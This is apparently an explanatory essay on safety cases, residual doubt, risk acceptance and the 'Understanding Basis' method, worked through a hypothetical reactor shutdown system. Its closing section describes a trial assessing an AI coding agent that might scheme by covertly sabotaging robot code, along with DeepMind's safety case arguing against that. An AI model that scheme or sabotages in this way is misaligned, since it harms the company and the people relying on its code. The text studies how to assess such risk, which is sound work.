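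*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) contains a more extreme example. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who assessed the black-hole risk, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A judge could learn very little about the actual risk from that figure, even if the calculation was correct, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is much larger.

Ord and colleagues were more impressed by the structure of the three-layer safety analysis by Mangano and Steven Giddings. First, several physical theories imply that a black hole of this kind would decay at once. Second, if it did not decay, it would probably keep its electric charge, and the black holes that cosmic rays produce would then be dangerous too. Third, if it were both stable and neutral, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to do any harm, or cosmic rays would already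 have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

A second argument helps most when its flaws are independent of the first one's. In the one-in-a-billion example, two independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, would have a one-in-a-million chance of both being flawed, and the total risk would fall from about one in a million to about two in a billion. But if one flaw in ten affected both arguments, the total risk would be about one in 10 million. The developer's design calculations and simulated demands could share a flaw in this way because both use the same plant model.

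### A bound for the shutdown system

The hardest quantity to estimate is the risk that remains if the argument is wrong. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) avoid estimating it by assuming the worst case. They start from a statement that an expert might be willing to make, such as "I am 99 per cent confident that the system fails at most once in 10,000 demands."

Let y be the claimed limit on the failure probability and x the expert's doubt that the system meets it. With probability 1 − x, the true failure probability is at most y, and the worst possibility is that it equals y. With probability x, it is higher than y, and the worst possibility is that it equals 1, so that the system fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

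(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

For the shutdown system, x is 0.01 and y is 0.0001, so the bound is about 0.0101, or 1 in 99. This is about a hundred times the limit that the expert was 99 per cent sure the system met.

The bound can never be smaller than the doubt. Suppose the director's company needs a failure probability of at most 0.001, and the developer hopes to show this by arguing for a stricter limit of 0.0001. Setting x + y − xy equal to 0.001 gives a doubt of about 0.0009, so the developer needs 99.91 per cent confidence in the stricter limit. If the company needed a failure probability of at most 0.00001, the expert would have to be more than 99.999 per cent confident. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

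People used this kind of reasoning informally when Britain licensed the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the case. The software-based protection system was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A wider review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant had a simpler second system, and the regulators accepted that figure. Some of those involved seem to have reasoned that because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. But the paper reports no clear answer to how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident the regulator needed them to be. Later tests supported the 1 in 1,000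 figure with high confidence.

The bound is a worst case because it assumes that the system is certain to fail if the developer's figure is wrong. If the developer could show that the figure was wrong by no more than a factor of 100, the worst possible failure probability would be 0.01 instead of 1, and the bound would drop from 0.0101 to about 0.0002. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this option but consider such a limit harder to defend. Confidence that the system might be perfect lowers the bound much less. Even if the expert thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the system could never fail, the bound would still be about 0.01, because the 1 per cent doubt accounts for nearly all of it.

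Less extreme doubts also raise the average. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety function from a published nuclear case study. Three had strong doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90 per cent confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, yet the average failure probability implied by their judgments was about 1 in 100. A small chance that the system is very unreliable raises the average greatly, so the failure rate an expert considers most likely can be much lower than the average, which is the figure needed for a risk calculation.

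### What failure-free tests can support

Running the system without a failure is one way to reduce the doubt. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of getting through T hours without one is e^(−rT). For 99 per cent confidence that the rate is at most r, the test has to be long enough that a system failing at that rate would have only a 1 per cent chance of passing. So

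e^(−rT) = 0.01, which gives T = ln(100)/r, or about 4.6/r

To support the airliner target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour, engineers would need 4.6 billion failure-free test hours, or about 525,000 years. This assumes that the test conditions match real use and that somebody notices every failure.

The same reasoning works for systems that act only on demand. According to Bishop and colleagues, a system must handle 4,602 demands without failure to give 99 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The shutdown system would need about 46,000 to support a claim of less than 1 in 10,000. At ten minutes per simulated demand, that would take about 320 days on one test machine, or about a month on ten.

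Two people can both be 99 per cent confident that a system's failure probability is below the same limit, but for very different reasons. Someone who began with no opinion about the failure probability, and then saw 4,602 demands without a failure, would put the chance of failure on the next one at about 1 in 4,600. If someone says only that they are 99 per cent confident the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, the worst-case bound on that chance is about 1 in 91. This is much higher because the statement leaves out the test results, which rule out a system that always fails.

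Later work on conservative Bayesian inference combines an expert's initial confidence with a record of failure-free operation. Bishop and colleagues call the original bound very unforgiving until extensive operation of this kind supplements the expert's belief. Suppose the shutdown system handles 1,000 representative demands without failing. The worst alternative is now a system with a failure probability of about 1 in 900, rather than one that always fails. Such a system is unreliable enough to raise the bound but had roughly a one-in-three chance of passing, compared with nine in ten for a system that just met the developer's limit. The expert's doubt therefore falls from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, and the bound falls from 0.0101 to about 0.000104.

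More tests reduce a doubt only if they could have shown it to be justified, so more simulations of fast rises would not reduce a doubt about slow overheating.

Engineers use prior confidence of this kind to justify approving aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an assessor who is 95 per cent sure, before any testing, that the software has no critical faults. After n hours without a failure, the assessor can expect about another 10n hours without a critical failure, whereas testing alone would support only an even chance of another n. At first, regulators need assurance only for a few aircraft over a few months, so about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough. Experience in service can then justify wider use. The calculation depends heavily on the assessor's initial 95 per cent confidence.

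### Methods that give implausible numbers

These calculations apply to one claim at a time, but a safety case may contain hundreds of claims. Researchers have proposed many methods for combining the doubts about these claims into one score. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of these methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. For each, they tried to reproduce the inventors' example and then change it in a way that should have an obvious effect.

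One method scores how well the evidence supports the claim that engineers have dealt with all the hazards of a system. For a system with 21 hazards and good evidence for each, the score was 0.801. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence for one hazard almost worthless, the score fell only to 0.765, which was still acceptable under the method. They then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.079. An engineer could therefore make a bad argument look good by dividing the hazards more finely.

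Another method included people's confidence that they had found all the hazards. When that confidence fell from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90 to 86 per cent.

Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples to nine of the twelve methods. For the other three, they had no published example that they could both reproduce and usefully alter. The most substantial evidence for any method came from an experiment in which 31 master's students assessed short arguments. The method's answers differed from the students' by roughly one step on a five-step scale, about as much as the students' answers varied when they repeated the task. But the experimenters had used the students' answers to set the method's parameters, and results from a few short arguments can't show how well the method would work on a real safety case.

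Experts also have to guess the inputs, because nobody has reliable data on how strongly evidence such as a code review supports a claim about software. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) likewise criticises the scores as uncertain because they depend on subjective values. If an assessor guesses 0.9 for each of three claims and multiplies, the result is 0.729, which looks far more precise than the guesses behind it. Graydon and Holloway warn that such precision can lead readers to trust a number more than an equally uncertain judgement in words.

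They did not compare judgments of safety cases made with and without these methods, so their counterexamples don't show that people judge better without them. They argue that anyone who recommends a method for deciding whether to put a system into service bears the burden of proof. This seems fair, because a director can't tell from a score of 0.765 that one of the hazards has almost no evidence behind it.

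### Probabilities only for sound arguments

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods go wrong because people use them both to find out whether an argument holds and to measure how strongly it supports its conclusion. They would use logic and expert judgement for the first task, and attach probabilities only to arguments that assessors have already found sound. An assessor who found almost no evidence about one hazard, or had almost no confidence in the search for hazards, would reject the safety case without calculating a score for it.

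This answers the most extreme counterexamples well, although Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet tried their approach on them when they proposed it. They also slightly overstate the problem when they write that all twelve methods had given implausible results.

Bloomfield and Rushby's own methods for calculating confidence have also had problems. One multiplies together the confidence in each piece of evidence, and a more cautious one adds up the doubts. With 100 pieces of evidence, each 99 per cent certain, the first gives 37 per cent confidence in the whole argument and the second gives zero. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also notes that small doubts can add up to a significant one in a large argument. Both methods give a higher confidence when part of an argument is deleted, unless people adjust the other figures to reflect what is missing. Bloomfield and Rushby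 always meant the results for comparing arguments, not as absolute measures of confidence. In August 2025 they stopped recommending either method for general use, because they had developed new ones that take account of why the smaller claims support the larger one.

Other researchers are still looking for a better calculation. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes one that records belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately for each part of an argument, and illustrates it with one simple example. In objecting to the earlier methods, Graydon and Holloway argued that a plausible result in one example does not show that a method can be trusted in general.

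Even with a good method, the director would face the problem that Ord and colleagues identified. When assessors assign a probability to an argument because they have judged it sound, that probability depends on their judgement being right. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have missed a serious flaw, she has to allow for that separately, however carefully they calculated the rest.

### Two plants with the same number

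Suppose two directors each put the chance that their shutdown system will fail on the next demand at 0.0101. The first has a long service record showing that her system fails about once in 99 demands, for reasons that vary. The second has a new system that she is 99 per cent sure fails at most once in 10,000 demands, but she sees a 1 per cent chance that the argument for that rate is wrong and the system would fail on every demand.

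If each plant makes one demand a year for forty years, the first director has about a 1 in 3 chance of at least one failure. The second has about a 1 in 72 chance, because her 1 per cent doubt concerns a single fact about the system that stays the same from one demand to the next.

The two directors should also learn different things from experience. If the system responds successfully to a real demand, the first director learns almost nothing, but the second can rule out the possibility that her system never works. If the system fails instead, the first has seen something she expected to happen sooner or later, while the second should now be 99 per cent sure that her system never works. After a failure, a director who had only the figure of 0.0101 could not tell whether it was an occasional failure or the plant had never been protected.

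## What it takes to accept the remaining risk

Accepting a risk in the full sense means knowing what could go wrong, roughly how likely it is and whom it would hurt, and then deciding to go ahead. A director who knows only the figure of 0.0101 can still sign the form that starts her plant, and her company will record that she has accepted the risk, even though she doesn't know enough to accept it in this sense.

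Suppose two directors start identical plants, and nobody has tested how the shutdown systems respond to a slow rise in temperature. One director knows this, has judged the danger small enough, and has told the operators to watch for it. The other has never heard of slow overheating. If it later kills a worker, only the first director can explain why she took the chance, so that other people can judge her reasons.

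A person can also accept a gap in knowledge, as long as somebody has described it. The director may know that nobody has compared the plant model with a working reactor, ask how much harm an error in the model could do, and decide to accept the gap. But she can't accept a particular danger that nobody has thought of; she can only allow for the possibility that one exists. Bloomfield and Rushby grant that some residual risks are unavoidable, but they want people to accept them consciously and record the decision in the safety case.

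### Kinds of residual doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by where they arise in the safety argument. They have three categories, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tentatively adds the last one below:

- Deductiveness doubt. The smaller claims may leave something out, so that all of them could be true and the larger claim false.
- Evidential doubt. A whole type of evidence may have a small, systematic weakness. For example, a program that checks software may raise hundreds of alarms, and the people who dismiss the false ones will occasionally dismiss a real one.
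- Interior doubt. A step may be logically valid but rest on a justification that doesn't quite convince people that it applies to this system.
- Contextual doubt. Something outside the developer's control may change, such as the fuel supplier.

If people have found all the doubts in the first three categories, the probabilities of those doubts limit the chance that the top claim is false:

P(claim is false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

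A claim must be true if the argument for it leaves nothing out, the evidence is good and every step applies. So the claim can be false only if at least one doubt about these conditions is correct. If there are three doubts, with probabilities of 0.002, 0.004 and 0.001, the chance that the claim is false is at most their sum, 0.007.

The contextual category overlaps with the first because Bloomfield and Rushby count some surprises from a system's surroundings as deductiveness doubts. The contextual category is most useful for changes after approval, because somebody has to keep watching for those.

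Only some doubts may remain in a finished safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt "significant" if the risk it poses is above the threshold for concern, and the developer has to remove or reduce it. A "minor" doubt is below the threshold by itself, but many of them together might exceed it. They suggest that ten dismissed alarms might be acceptable when a hundred would not be. "Negligible" doubts stay below the threshold even in large numbers. A suspicion that the smaller claims don't support the larger one is too serious to leave open.

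To put a doubt in one of these classes, someone has to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a doubt where this may be impossible. An AI developer can't test whether its model could help with a kind of cyberattack that nobody has invented, so it promises to monitor incidents and take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. But the monitoring might miss the attack, and to accept that doubt, someone would have to estimate the harm from an attack that nobody can yet describe. The paper suggests relying more on resilience, by arguing that people could limit the damage whatever form it took. A director could do the same for unknown hazards, for example by relying on a strong containment building.

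### A system built to survive two faults

Bloomfield and Rushby's main example of a residual doubt is a system designed to withstand two faults. Past experience suggests that two is enough, but a third fault is always possible.

Suppose the developer offers the director a shutdown system with four temperature sensors, which works as long as any two of them do. The safety case shows that the system works with zero, one or two faults. It does not follow deductively that the system will cope with every fault it meets.

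The developer could state the assumption that there will never be more than two faults and attach a small probability that it is wrong, or it could attach an open objection to the step. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the open objection because it keeps the concern visible, whereas a small probability is easy to overlook once it is combined with hundreds of others.

Someone then has to assess the risk. If each sensor fails on one demand in 200 and the failures are independent, the chance that at least three of the four fail together is

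4 × (1/200)³ × (199/200) + (1/200)⁴

or about 1 in 2 million. But if 2 per cent of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all four, that cause alone defeats the system about once in 10,000 demands. This is 200 times as often, and it uses up the whole failure rate that the developer claims for the system.

The risk of a third fault is negligible if failures are independent but significant if they aren't. A director who has heard only that a third fault is very unlikely doesn't know which of these risks she is accepting. She can find out without studying the wiring, but she needs to know that the figure of 1 in 2 million assumes independent failures, and what grounds there are for that assumption.

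### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires an employer to reduce even a small risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The leading case concerns a Mr Edwards, who died when part of an underground roadway in a coal mine collapsed on him. His widow sued, and the National Coal Board replied that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*.

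Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine owner had an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of the mine's roads secure. The legal charity CASCAIDr, in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), explains that an owner could escape liability only by proving that securing them had not been reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could omit a precaution only if there was a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The Court of Appeal decided in 1949 that the National Coal Board had not proved this.

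The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most British workplaces, bases its guidance for inspectors on this judgment. A precaution may be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than its benefits are worth, and the greater the risk, the more a company should spend relative to those benefits. HSE has no formula for this. It does not consider whether a particular company can afford the precaution. If several options have acceptable costs relative to their benefits, the company has to choose the one that leaves the least risk.

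HSE also uses limits, which are its own policy and not part of the statute. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended to all industries a framework HSE had developed for nuclear power after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is normally unacceptable for a worker. For members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them for the benefit of society, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. Below about 1 in a million a year, the risk is "broadly acceptable" for both groups, and regulators will not usually press for further reductions. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if the company has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

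Lawyers and engineers dispute both the test and the limits. Nail (2025) notes in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that a Supreme Court judge called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute in 2011. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) proposed asking simply whether a measure is proportionate. Nail's law firm had suggested a test he describes as substantively identical. The government accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in principle in March 2026 but will not carry all of them out exactly as proposed, according to *Building our nuclear nation* (Minhinick, 2026).

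The Taskforce also objects to how ONR has applied the one-in-a-million level. A standard radiation model puts the risk of fatal cancer at 5 per cent per sievert, so a risk of 1 in a million corresponds to a dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical treatment. This comparison doesn't prove the target is too strict, because a person's existing exposure to radon doesn't justify adding to it. The Taskforce's stronger complaint is that operators now aim for a level meant only to tell inspectors when to stop asking for more.

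### The same plant above and below the limit

Suppose the plant's shutdown system faces one demand a year, and any failure kills one particular worker. If the developer's figure is right, that worker's risk of death is 0.0001 a year, or 1 in 10,000. This is a tenth of HSE's limit for workers and a hundred times the broadly acceptable level, so the risk is tolerable if the company has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. (ONR has stricter targets for nuclear accidents, so a real inspector would be harder to satisfy.)

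HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major chemical hazards and since withdrawn, suggests that operators ask what more they could do and why they haven't done it. Suppose the plant's operator could add a second shutdown channel. If the channel removed the risk completely, it would prevent 0.004 deaths over forty years. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit would be £6,600. The guidance mentions a suggested upper limit of ten for the ratio of cost to benefit. At that ratio, the operator would have to spend up to £66,000 on the channel. But an accident would also wreck the reactor and contaminate the site, and the guidance counts avoiding such losses as a benefit, so in practice the operator would have to spend far more.

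Suppose the director uses the cautious bound of 0.0101, which allows for a 1 per cent chance that the developer's figure is wrong. The worker's risk of death is then about 1 in 99 a year, ten times the limit. Under the chemical guidance, an operator must reduce a risk this high almost regardless of cost. The plant has moved from tolerable to intolerable solely because of doubt about the developer's figure, with no change to the sensors, the software or the developer's claim about them.

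The company could fairly object that 0.0101 is a worst case, not a best estimate. If the system handled a thousand representative demands without failing, the bound would fall to about 0.000104, and the plant would be well under the limit again without any change to its equipment. If a plant's risk looks intolerable because of uncertainty, its director should therefore find out what further tests would cost before buying more hardware.

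Worse, comparing such figures with a limit rewards less careful companies unless someone independent checks what each company has investigated. A company that never asks about slow overheating has no doubt to record, so it can report 0.0001 and pass. A more careful company that asks but can't fully answer reports 0.0101 and fails.

### Who may accept how much

Under the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, those who create risks are responsible for managing them. That makes the company responsible, but it doesn't settle which of its employees may sign. The US military has an explicit rule in MIL-STD-882E, its standard for system safety (2012, amended in 2023). Engineers grade each hazard by its severity and probability, and the grade determines who may accept the risk:

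| Grade of risk | Who may accept it |
|---|---|
| High | The head of acquisition for a whole service or defence agency |
| Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Medium or low | The manager of the programme |

Before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, a representative of the people who will use the system has to agree formally.

If the standard applied to the plant, the developer's figure would give about a 1 in 250 chance of a fatal failure in forty years, which is a high risk by the standard's example figures. If the developer had instead claimed one failure in a million demands, the chance would be 1 in 25,000. That is only a serious risk, so a less senior official could accept it. But a 1 per cent doubt about that claim would put the worst-case chance above 1 in 100, making the risk high again. If the engineers leave their doubts out of the calculation, they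 may send the decision to someone who has no authority to make it.

Senior officials decide whether to accept large risks because they can delay a programme, find more money or cancel it. The programme manager can do less about a risk but probably understands it better. Nothing in the table ensures that senior officials know when to refuse a risk.

### The Nimrod sign-off

BAE Systems prepared the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005 for a project team at the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the team's independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), when the three organisations met in 2004 to hand over the work, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished. But it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work.

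The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read them. The project team then classified the outstanding hazards itself. It rated one of them, the risk of fuel leaking onto a hot-air duct and catching fire, as "tolerable". In September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire shortly after refuelling in the air. Haddon-Cave concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on that duct.

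He judged that the loss was avoidable and that the safety case was the best chance to find the danger. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for thirty years, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. He also proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to encourage their authors to look for danger.

Lack of understanding was only one of the causes. Haddon-Cave also criticised years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, and an official who understood the aircraft perfectly might still have struggled to ground it. But stopping the sign-off would have taken very little understanding. Someone who knew nothing about fuel pipes could have learned that the work was unfinished by asking how many hazards were still open.

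### The sentencing statement

Bloomfield and Rushby propose that an assessor finish by writing a sentencing statement, in which the assessor judges the system adequately safe or unsafe, or says that the safety case is insufficient to support a judgement. The assessor must give reasons under headings that include understanding of the system, the context and importance of the decision, the reasoning from evidence to claim, and the quality of the evidence. Under other headings, the assessor explains what doubts they explored, what evidence could have disproved the case, and how they dealt with bias.

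The plant's assessor would find some of this easy. He would struggle to explain clearly how simulations of fast temperature rises support a claim about every demand. He would have to admit that gap in his own words, and the director could read his account before she signed.

QinetiQ's representatives would have found it hard to write a truthful statement about reports they hadn't read. They could still have written "I understand the system" without reading them. The statement is more useful if it must include specifics, such as a test result that would have changed the assessor's mind, because a colleague can check those against the reports.

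### Whether acceptance requires understanding

Bloomfield holds that a decision about a risk is valid only if the person making it understands the risk well enough. One reason to agree is that accepting a risk means choosing it over alternatives such as more tests or a smaller plant. A patient who signs a consent form thinking it is for the left knee hasn't agreed to an operation on the right one. Similarly, a director who thinks the shutdown system was tested on slow temperature rises hasn't agreed to run it without those tests.

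The comparison with a patient's consent fails when something goes wrong. A patient who misunderstood the consent form has a complaint against the surgeon, but a director who misunderstood the safety case has no such complaint against a worker injured at her plant. If a lack of understanding cancelled her acceptance of the risk, a director could avoid responsibility by not reading the safety case. Barrett and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that decision-makers need sufficient understanding to be held accountable. A director who signs without understanding is still accountable, because it was her job to understand, but she has no justification for her decision.

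People also properly accept many risks without working through them. According to HSE, a company that follows relevant good practice usually doesn't need to consider separately whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because others did so when they established the practice. Relying on other people's understanding in this way is reasonable, provided that somebody can tell whether the practice fits. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce describes how some ONR inspectors treated a 30-centimetre limit on lifting fuel at Sizewell B as good practice for a reactor of a fundamentally different design. One proposal for meeting the limit was a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much extra time and cost. This mistake is easy to make, although the Taskforce criticises ONR and its account is probably not the most sympathetic.

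The most serious objection is that the wrong person accepts the risk. Even if the director understands the risk perfectly, her understanding can't replace the consent of the worker who would die, and nobody has asked him. The British test doesn't require his consent either, since HSE assesses risk for a hypothetical person, such as someone in good health who works forty hours a week near the hazard. The American rule gives users a representative, but not the people who live next door.

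Requiring everyone's consent would go too far the other way, because a single neighbour could then close even a plant that heats the whole town. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a weaker condition, that a person's exposure be part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The worker might accept the plant's risks as fair if he also benefits from risks that other people bear, and if the company has not simply given the most dangerous job to those least able to refuse it. The director could not determine whether these conditions are met from engineering knowledge alone.

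The objection gives the director a stronger reason to understand the risk, even though it shows that understanding is not enough. According to HSE, people who tolerate a risk for the sake of some benefit expect that somebody has properly assessed it. The worker can't check the plant model himself. If the director hasn't understood the risk and has no good reason to rely on someone who has, the worker's tolerance rests on a false belief about what she has done.

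The people exposed to the risk can also have some say through the government. The Taskforce argues that ministers should define tolerable nuclear risk, because the definition depends on how society values the benefits and dangers of nuclear power. It says regulators have had to define it themselves because ministers have not, and it asked for a definition by June 2026. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that at the end of September the government's clarification of its risk definitions was more than 90 days late.

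## Writing down why the understanding is sufficient

The worker who would die if the shutdown system failed can't tell from the director's signature or the safety case whether the director understood the risk. In April 2026 Bloomfield proposed the Understanding Basis, a document setting out the argument that the available understanding is sufficient for a particular decision. It uses the tools of an Assurance 2.0 safety case. That August, Barrett and colleagues, including Bloomfield, developed the proposal into a step-by-step method and tried it on a fictional robotics company.

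An Understanding Basis covers the understanding that a team has written down. A director could leave even an excellent one unread, so her own Personal Understanding Statement covers whether she has understood it.

### What the director has to understand

Barrett and colleagues list four things that a decision-maker needs to understand:

- The safety justification, which for the plant is mainly the developer's safety case.
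- The system in its context. The team has to state what lies inside the system's boundary, what surrounds it, what is out of scope, and how the system could change while the safety claim is in force. The plant's context includes the technicians who calibrate both sensors and the company that supplies the fuel.
- The decision, including its purpose, who answers for it, what would follow from a mistake, and whether anyone could reverse it.
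- The choice of that decision over the alternatives.

The team describes the decision and its alternatives in a companion document, the Decision Basis.

A director could understand the safety justification, the plant and the decision perfectly and still go wrong by answering the wrong question. Suppose the company asks her whether the reactor is safe enough to start at full power on 1 December, since the town needs heating. She studies the shutdown system for a month and concludes that the remaining risk is worth taking to keep people warm. But the town's old gas boilers could run for one more winter at little cost. She would never learn this from papers about the shutdown system, which were written on the assumption that the reactor would heat the town. Barrett and colleagues therefore treat the choice of decision as a gate, meaning that if the director can't justify it, her understanding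 is insufficient however well she has grasped everything else.

If the director has to explain why the company chose the reactor over the boilers, someone can then ask why it chose heating over insulating the houses, and the questions could go on for ever. A sensible limit might be the options that she, or someone she can appeal to, has the authority to choose. If the board has ruled out the gas boilers, she can't bring them back, but she can tell the board that her judgement of the risk depends on there being no other way to heat the town.

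### How each part is justified

The team then has to show that its understanding is good enough, which takes four kinds of analysis.

One check is whether the argument is internally coherent. Most of this is the ordinary Assurance 2.0 assessment, but Barrett and colleagues add some prompts. Does the written narrative match the formal argument? Does the evidence for one part weaken another part? Do specialists from different fields use the same words in the same sense? At the plant, the hardware team might count a sensor as working if it sends any reading, while the software team assumes a working sensor is accurate to within a degree. The director would then be wrong to combine the two teams' figures, even if each team's figures were right.

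Tethering connects the argument to the facts. The team has to say not only what each piece of evidence supports, but also where it came from and why anyone should trust it. For the simulated demands, that means recording which version of the software the developer tested and who built the plant model. The team also has to judge how strongly the results favour the claim. Assurance 2.0 uses confirmation measures such as K for this.

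The team must also list the argument's simplifications and decide whether they are true enough for this decision. Barrett and colleagues sort them into three groups, illustrated here with the plant's safety case. Multiplying the failure rates of the two temperature sensors is a felicitous falsehood, as long as shared causes of failure are rare enough. "The fuel supplier will stay the same until the next review" is a useful assumption, which lets the work go ahead and may well be true but doesn't help anyone understand how the plant works. "The plant never heats up slowly" is an unsupported claim, and the team should record it as a defeater until someone finds evidence for it.

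External coherence is how well the case agrees with outside sources. Agreement counts in its favour, and the team has to acknowledge and explain any disagreement. If other plants report that similar shutdown systems fail once in 1,000 demands, a developer who claims that this one is ten times better has to explain why. A new kind of sensor might be a convincing reason. Agreement with the other plants would count for less if they had all taken their figures from the same manufacturer.

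### Coherence that comes from leaving things out

A safety case can fit together neatly because its authors have left out whatever didn't fit. Barrett and colleagues call this pathological coherence and offer six prompts for detecting it, which amount to the following questions:

- Have the authors excluded any awkward facts?
- Do they admit doubts in one part of the case and then disregard them in the overall conclusion?
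- Have they taken other explanations seriously?
- Does the case hold together only because they have drawn the system's boundary narrowly?
- Have they represented the experts who disagree, or smoothed their views away?
- Do they explain anomalies away too easily?

The question about doubts applies to the Nimrod case. Anyone who compared BAE Systems' reports with the impression the company gave at the handover meeting would have noticed how many hazards were still open.

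The question about anomalies reflects Bloomfield's worry, taken from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, that people who meet something unprecedented first try to force it into their old categories. Suppose the core temperature creeps upwards for several hours during commissioning, and the engineers blame a faulty sensor. A week later it happens again, and they blame a different sensor. Each explanation is plausible, but by accepting both, the engineers dismiss the only direct evidence that the plant can heat up slowly. Bloomfield wants the Understanding Basis to allow that the whole framework may be wrong, so that engineers have a reason to stop finding a separate explanation for each anomaly.

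People who have suppressed a fact have trouble finding it by questioning themselves. If the company's engineers answer the prompts alone, they will probably answer "no" to all six and believe it. The prompts should be more useful to an assessor who can ask to see the discarded readings.

### From scoping to a verdict

The method has five stages:

1. Scoping. Before anything else, there must be an existing safety case, a named decision, a person who answers for it, and a statement of what the decision is for and what a mistake would cost.
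2. Building the Understanding Basis. Domain experts put the safety case into Assurance 2.0 form, if it isn't already, and carry out the analyses. They hand over the result with their own account of where the understanding is thin.
3. Reflection by the decision-maker, who works through the material and writes the Personal Understanding Statement.
4. Revision. When the decision-maker finds a problem, the experts may revise the Understanding Basis, the decision-maker may record a justified reliance on someone else, or the decision may have to wait. The decision itself can change at this stage.
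5. The verdict. The understanding is "sufficient", "sufficient subject to reservations" or "insufficient", and the records behind the verdict must be good enough for an outsider to check it.

The verdict is about understanding, so it doesn't settle whether the plant should start.

"Sufficient subject to reservations" is the verdict easiest to abuse, because Barrett and colleagues don't specify how serious a reservation can be. The director's reservation might be that nobody has tested a slow rise in temperature, which is a reason not to run the reactor at full power, or that she hasn't read the report on the backup generator's paintwork, which hardly matters. A reservation would be harder to misuse if she had to state what she will not do until somebody resolves it. For example, she could state that she will keep the reactor at low power until the developer has tested slow rises.

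### The robotics trial

Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy tried the method over 12 weeks, supported by a research leader and the method's developer. The participants played domain experts, who write the Understanding Basis, and decision-makers, who have to rely on it.

Their imaginary company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work beside people in places like car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants to speed up software development with an AI coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. The team focused on the danger of scheming, where the agent might covertly pursue aims the company did not intend, for instance by sabotaging the robots' code. It defined unacceptable harm over the products' lifetime as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

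#### Starting from someone else's safety case

The team hoped to reuse DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, because that would take both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation, and the model did not have both. The team drew on an outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), on which six reviewers had spent about four person-months. The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly, but could not tell whether the company had used it to approve the model or had meant it only as research.

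Judged as support for a real deployment, the case had serious gaps. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or described the system and its surroundings in enough detail. It had listed objections to its own argument without resolving them or explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable. The reviewers thought its tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in use. They also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and nobody had needed to hide anything. (That was an accident, so it shows how much damage one accepted change can do, but not how easily a scheming model could get such a change accepted.)

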